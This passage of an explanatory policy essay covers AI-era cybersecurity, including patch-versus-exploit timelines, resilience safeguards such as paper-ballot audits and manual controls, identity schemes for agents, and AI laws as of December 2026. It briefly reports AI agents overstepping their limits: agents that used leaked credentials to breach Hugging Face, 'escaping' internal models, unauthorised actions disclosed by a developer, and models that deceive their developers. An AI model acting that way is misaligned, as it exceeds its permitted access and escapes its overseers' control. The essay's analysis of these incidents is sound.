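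Early accidents help only if institutions learn from them. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that in 1988 disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Within weeks, the US government had funded the first computer emergency response team. Perhaps the accidents of 2026 will have a similar effect, but so far the clearest measurements of how quickly defenders act are not encouraging.

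### The race between a patch and an attack

When a company discloses a flaw in its software, it usually publishes a patch, and attackers start working on a way to use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed it. If an organisation takes P days to install the patch and attackers take A days to build an attack, the organisation is exposed for

E = P − A days, or not at all if P is less than A.

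A utility that takes 30 days to patch a flaw is exposed for 10 days if attackers need 20 days to build an attack. If they need only one day, the utility is exposed for 29 days, even though it patches just as quickly.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative figure means that attackers were, on average, using the flaw before a patch existed, and patching quickly cannot prevent those attacks.

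Other figures count from the disclosure of a vulnerability. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports an average of three days for the third quarter of 2026, based on data from the security company Rapid7.

Organisations are taking longer to patch software flaws. In Verizon's annual study of more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

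If attackers take three days to exploit a flaw, organisations are exposed for about 40 days on Verizon's figure and 84 on Moody's. These are rough estimates, because they subtract an average from a median and the data come from different organisations. But they suggest that even faster attacks would do little further harm to organisations that patch slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) cites a forecast that the average time to exploitation will fall to one minute in 2027. For an organisation that patches in 43 days, that would add only three days of exposure, whereas patching in 10 days would remove 33. Faster attacks would matter more to organisations that patch quickly. For example, a hospital that always patches in two days is protected if attackers need three days, but would be exposed if they needed only a minute.

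AI doesn't explain most of this lag. Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Even in the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8% of reports, according to Pogorelec. The lag is therefore older than agents, so there is less reason to expect defenders to overcome it suddenly.

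A campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, shows how automation can help attackers. Four days after an advisory in August 2026, an attacker began building and testing exploits, and the first real break-in came less than four hours later. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that the security firm GreyNoise identified victims at 395 organisations in 48 countries. But the attacker gained control of the wider office network at only 12 of them, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt. Other defences protected many organisations that had not patched in time.

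### What else defenders can do in the time they have

A utility doesn't have to patch every flaw at once. Rapid7 found that attackers had exploited only 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The US government sets deadlines for fixing the flaws that attackers use, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* lists 1,814 flaws with deadlines. These are binding for federal civilian agencies but only advisory for a town's waterworks.

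Patches also don't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password. In Rapid7's 2025 data, 43.9% of intrusions began with valid accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication, and only 7% began with a software flaw. Mandiant puts the share that began with an exploit at 32%. The two companies see different victims, so neither figure represents all intrusions, but in both datasets most intrusions began without an exploit.

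Patching in a hurry is risky because a faulty update can stop the system it was supposed to protect. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that companies blamed some outages in November 2026 on rushed patches. A drinking water plant can't restart its control computers whenever a supplier publishes an update. It may do better to disconnect the vulnerable machine first and patch it later.

Containing an attack by AI agents requires somebody with the authority to disconnect the affected machines. In September 2026, agents attacked the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, said that it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, another 19 hours to begin responding, and nine more hours to contain it. About two thirds of the total time passed before the response began, so letting the night shift disconnect machines without permission would have saved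 far more time than a better alarm. The drawback is that the night shift will sometimes disconnect a machine unnecessarily.

### Agents that find flaws for defenders

Defenders have capable agents too. Before making Claude Mythos widely available, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to patch flaws the model had found in important software. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* lists JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft among the participants. In October 2026, a single researcher used AI to find a set of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years and that the analysis took one week instead of months.

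After finding the flaws, defenders still had to fix them before attackers could exploit them. Someone tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patch came out, and more attempts followed within 19 minutes of publication. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the code before and after to see what changed. In November, Google described a system called exploit_agent, whose operators had configured it to do this automatically.

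The benefit of finding flaws therefore depends on how fast people install the patches. Suppose a utility's software has ten hidden flaws. If nobody looks for them, attackers find two and can use each for 300 days, a total of 600 days of exposure. Now suppose defenders' agents find all ten, their developers publish patches, and attackers turn each patch into an attack in three days. The total exposure is

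10 × (43 − 3) = 400 days for a utility that patches in 43 days, and

10 × (87 − 3) = 840 days for one that takes 87.

The searches help the faster utility and, at least for a while, hurt the slower one. The example overstates the danger from published flaws, since attackers ignore most of them. All ten flaws are also gone once the utility has installed the patches. But the example suggests that a free AI agent that searches for flaws is of limited use to a small town unless the town also has someone to install the fixes. CyberScoop reports that Verizon's researchers already blamed the slowdown in patching on too many flaws and too little time.

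### Paper ballots, hand-operated valves and a second phone call

Some of the best safeguards work the same way whether the attacker is a person, a script or an agent. This is valuable because, as Rescorla points out, much AI-generated content can't be reliably detected.

Paper ballots protect the count even if an agent alters every electronic total. Counting them all again by hand would be slow, so officials can check a random sample instead, in what is known as a risk-limiting audit. Suppose the announced winner leads by two percentage points. Switching one vote narrows or widens a lead by two votes, so a machine would have to have recorded at least 1% of ballots wrongly to turn a loser into this winner. If officials draw 300 ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it, the chance of finding no mistake is at most about

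0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

or 5%. If they find mistakes, they draw more ballots and, if necessary, recount everything. For a lead of m, expressed as a fraction, they need about 6/m ballots however many people voted, so a lead of 0.2 points takes about 3,000. Where the machines keep only totals and no record of each ballot, the number is closer to 6/m², or 15,000 for the two-point lead.

The cost is mostly printing, secure storage and staff time. An audit can only confirm that the count matches the paper. In some places a touchscreen prints the ballot, and few voters check it carefully. In a University of Michigan experiment published in 2020, voters who were not reminded to check their ballots reported fewer than 7% of planted errors to a poll worker. An audit would also not detect that someone had deleted voters from the register or kept them at home with a false rumour.

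Utilities can protect themselves by keeping equipment that people can operate by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, switched the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. To keep this option, a utility has to pay every year for enough trained staff, drills and equipment with manual controls. Manual operation also works less well against many attacks at once. If agents disable 50 pumping stations and the company has five crews that each need two hours per station, the last station restarts after 20 hours.

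A call-back check protects against an imitated voice. When someone who sounds like the director phones to ask for a payment or a new password, the clerk hangs up and calls the number in the staff directory. Mandiant found that voice-based deception accounted for 11% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, often through calls to IT help desks. Calling back takes only a few minutes, but it fails if the attacker has changed the number in the directory or if the clerk is too afraid of the director to hang up. It also does little to help an emergency dispatcher, because a caller who doesn't pick up may be in danger.

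Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a similar approach to biological weapons. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences without knowing whether the buyer had help from AI.

### Telling agents and people apart

The planning clerk with 5,000 letters needs a different kind of protection, because it matters to her whether people wrote them. Website operators also need it if they want to give an agent less access than the agent's owner has.

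One proposal is to give agents identifiers, somewhat like number plates. The operator registers the agent and receives a secret digital key. The agent signs each request with the key, and a website can check the signature, look up who is responsible and block that operator if necessary. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* proposes that Congress create an "Autonomy Passport", issued before release, for agents with advanced capabilities such as handling money or running code. With an identifier, the Philadelphia police could have traced the false murder tip to its source on the day it arrived, instead of 81 days later.

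Someone would have to run the register, and honest users would lose some privacy. The main weakness is that criminals can leave the identifier off, particularly when they run an open-weight model on their own computers. Identifiers are therefore much more useful against unauthorised actions than against misuse.

Limited permissions restrict what an agent can do, even if it tries to do more. The café owner could let her agent fill in the permit form but allow it to send at most three emails, and only to the city and her insurer. Rescorla describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. Mint's *Agentic AI can be given access to digital public infrastructure* similarly calls for governments to secure the systems that agents reach, since nobody can foresee everything an agent will encounter.

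Tighter permissions make agents less useful, because the agents have to stop and ask more often. The permissions also fail when an agent finds credentials that give it more access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came across leaked credentials in public archives while looking for something else. After the attack, Hugging Face replaced all its access tokens and stopped its programs from reading the credentials of the machines they ran on. Criminals won't limit their own agents, so the owners of the systems they attack have to do it.

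Proof of personhood, the kind of anonymous credential suggested for public comments, could also limit each person to one account per website. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each person once and gives them a digital credential. The credential produces a different code for each website but the same code every time it is used there, so a forum can refuse a second account without learning the person's name or tracking them on other sites.

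People can still rent out their credentials. At €5 each, credentials for the 201 invented supporters who could swing a neighbourhood forum would cost about €1,000. That price would deter a café owner but not a government. The checks also exclude people without the right documents, give the issuer a lot of power, and don't stop real people from posting whatever an app writes for them.

Platforms can instead look for coordination, such as accounts that appear together, share the same sources or always support one another. But this method can wrongly flag a large number of real people. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the real ones. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts are real. Trade unions and church groups also coordinate, and the operators of a well-run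 swarm would try to make it look less coordinated than those groups.

Rescorla suggests making it easier to prove that legitimate content is genuine. For example, an election office could digitally sign its announcements. This wouldn't remove any fakes, and it would help only voters whose apps checked the signature.

### The law in December 2026

Most of the new AI laws put duties on the companies that develop the largest models, but these laws differ a lot in which harms they cover.

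| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Main duties | Harms it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | in force; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | document models and training data; for the most powerful models, also test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents | large-scale misuse and loss of control |
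| California's frontier AI law | in force since January 2026 | publish a safety plan, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | severe misuse and loss of control |
| Illinois' rules on AI in employment | in force since January 2026 | employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when they use it | unfair hiring decisions, including by public employers |
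| White House accord of 29 September | voluntary | internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | potentially misuse and unauthorised action, if companies comply |
| US work on incident reporting | under discussion | report AI-related attacks and flaws | attacks on infrastructure, after they happen |

California's reporting rule has a high threshold. Loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and a separate provision covers models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. The false murder tip and the retrieval of Georgia's vote counts would fall well short of both thresholds, so the law is better suited to preventing a disaster than to measuring how often agents overstep.

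Europe has broader rules, but it has postponed those most relevant to public decisions. The AI Act classifies as high-risk many systems that decide on benefits, assist judges or influence elections, and requires human oversight and records of what they do. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that most of these duties now begin in December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an agent that helps a European benefits office make decisions falls mainly under older data protection and administrative laws.

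The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An outside auditor could catch the sort of carelessness that led to the Hugging Face breach. But the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) describes the accord as one that companies police themselves, and no court can enforce it.

According to Kurir, an American task force discussed in November how companies and operators of critical infrastructure should report AI-related attacks and flaws, focusing on banks, energy companies and emergency services. These reports could warn other targets, though they would not stop the first attack. They would also provide some of the missing evidence about how long services take to recover and whether attacks succeed more often. Measuring the success rate would require operators to report failed attempts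 too.

Few of these measures impose requirements on the organisations that use agents. In September, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill to change that. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for deploying agents securely, including ways to verify what the agents do. Such standards could reduce unauthorised actions, though a county with two IT staff would need help to follow them.

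None of the measures in the table addresses a flood of honest appeals, and they do little about influence operations that run on small open-weight models.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that rules about public releases aren't enough and that safeguards should also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Toh also calls on the government to examine systemic failures to inform meaningful regulation, which would go further than investigating a single incident.

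The events of 2026 support the first proposal particularly well. The Hugging Face breach and most of the unauthorised actions that Anthropic disclosed came from tests or internal work, so checks required only before a public release would have come too late. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

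California's law partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state. But inspecting internal work more closely would require giving inspectors access to valuable trade secrets and some of the most dangerous models, and thieves would then have another place to steal them from.

### Whether regulation entrenches large companies

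Opponents of regulation warn that it could protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. If a safety programme costs $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 10%. The smaller company may leave the market, and customers and governments would then have fewer suppliers to choose from.

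Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan and later joined OpenAI, makes a related case against licensing. He argues that a single body deciding which models companies could release would have too much power over too general a technology, and that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it. But he also rejects doing nothing, and thinks private organisations could do much of the work of checking companies' safety claims. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of advanced AI for security reasons and worries that this could lead to "self-entrenching power concentration".

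Large companies may see an advantage in certain rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. But companies can also support a rule because it's sensible, so their approval is weak evidence that such a body would entrench them.

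Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption like this answers much of the objection about costs, but it also leaves out a small company that releases a capable open-weight model. Extending the rules to such models would remove some of the cheapest alternatives to the large companies' products, and it might not work anyway. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, warned in June that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep these capabilities from attackers.

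Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that large companies are already entrenched, partly because Congress never regulated the markets for data, cloud computing and app stores on which AI depends. Without a suitable law, the federal government improvises. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. A small company would have been much less likely to negotiate such a reversal. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests and also promote competition.

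Spending on resilience avoids most of this dispute. For example, a law requiring water companies to test their manual controls every year would give no AI company an advantage over another. The water companies would bear the cost, but the small ones that most need the protection are the least able to pay for the tests, so the government would probably have to fund them.
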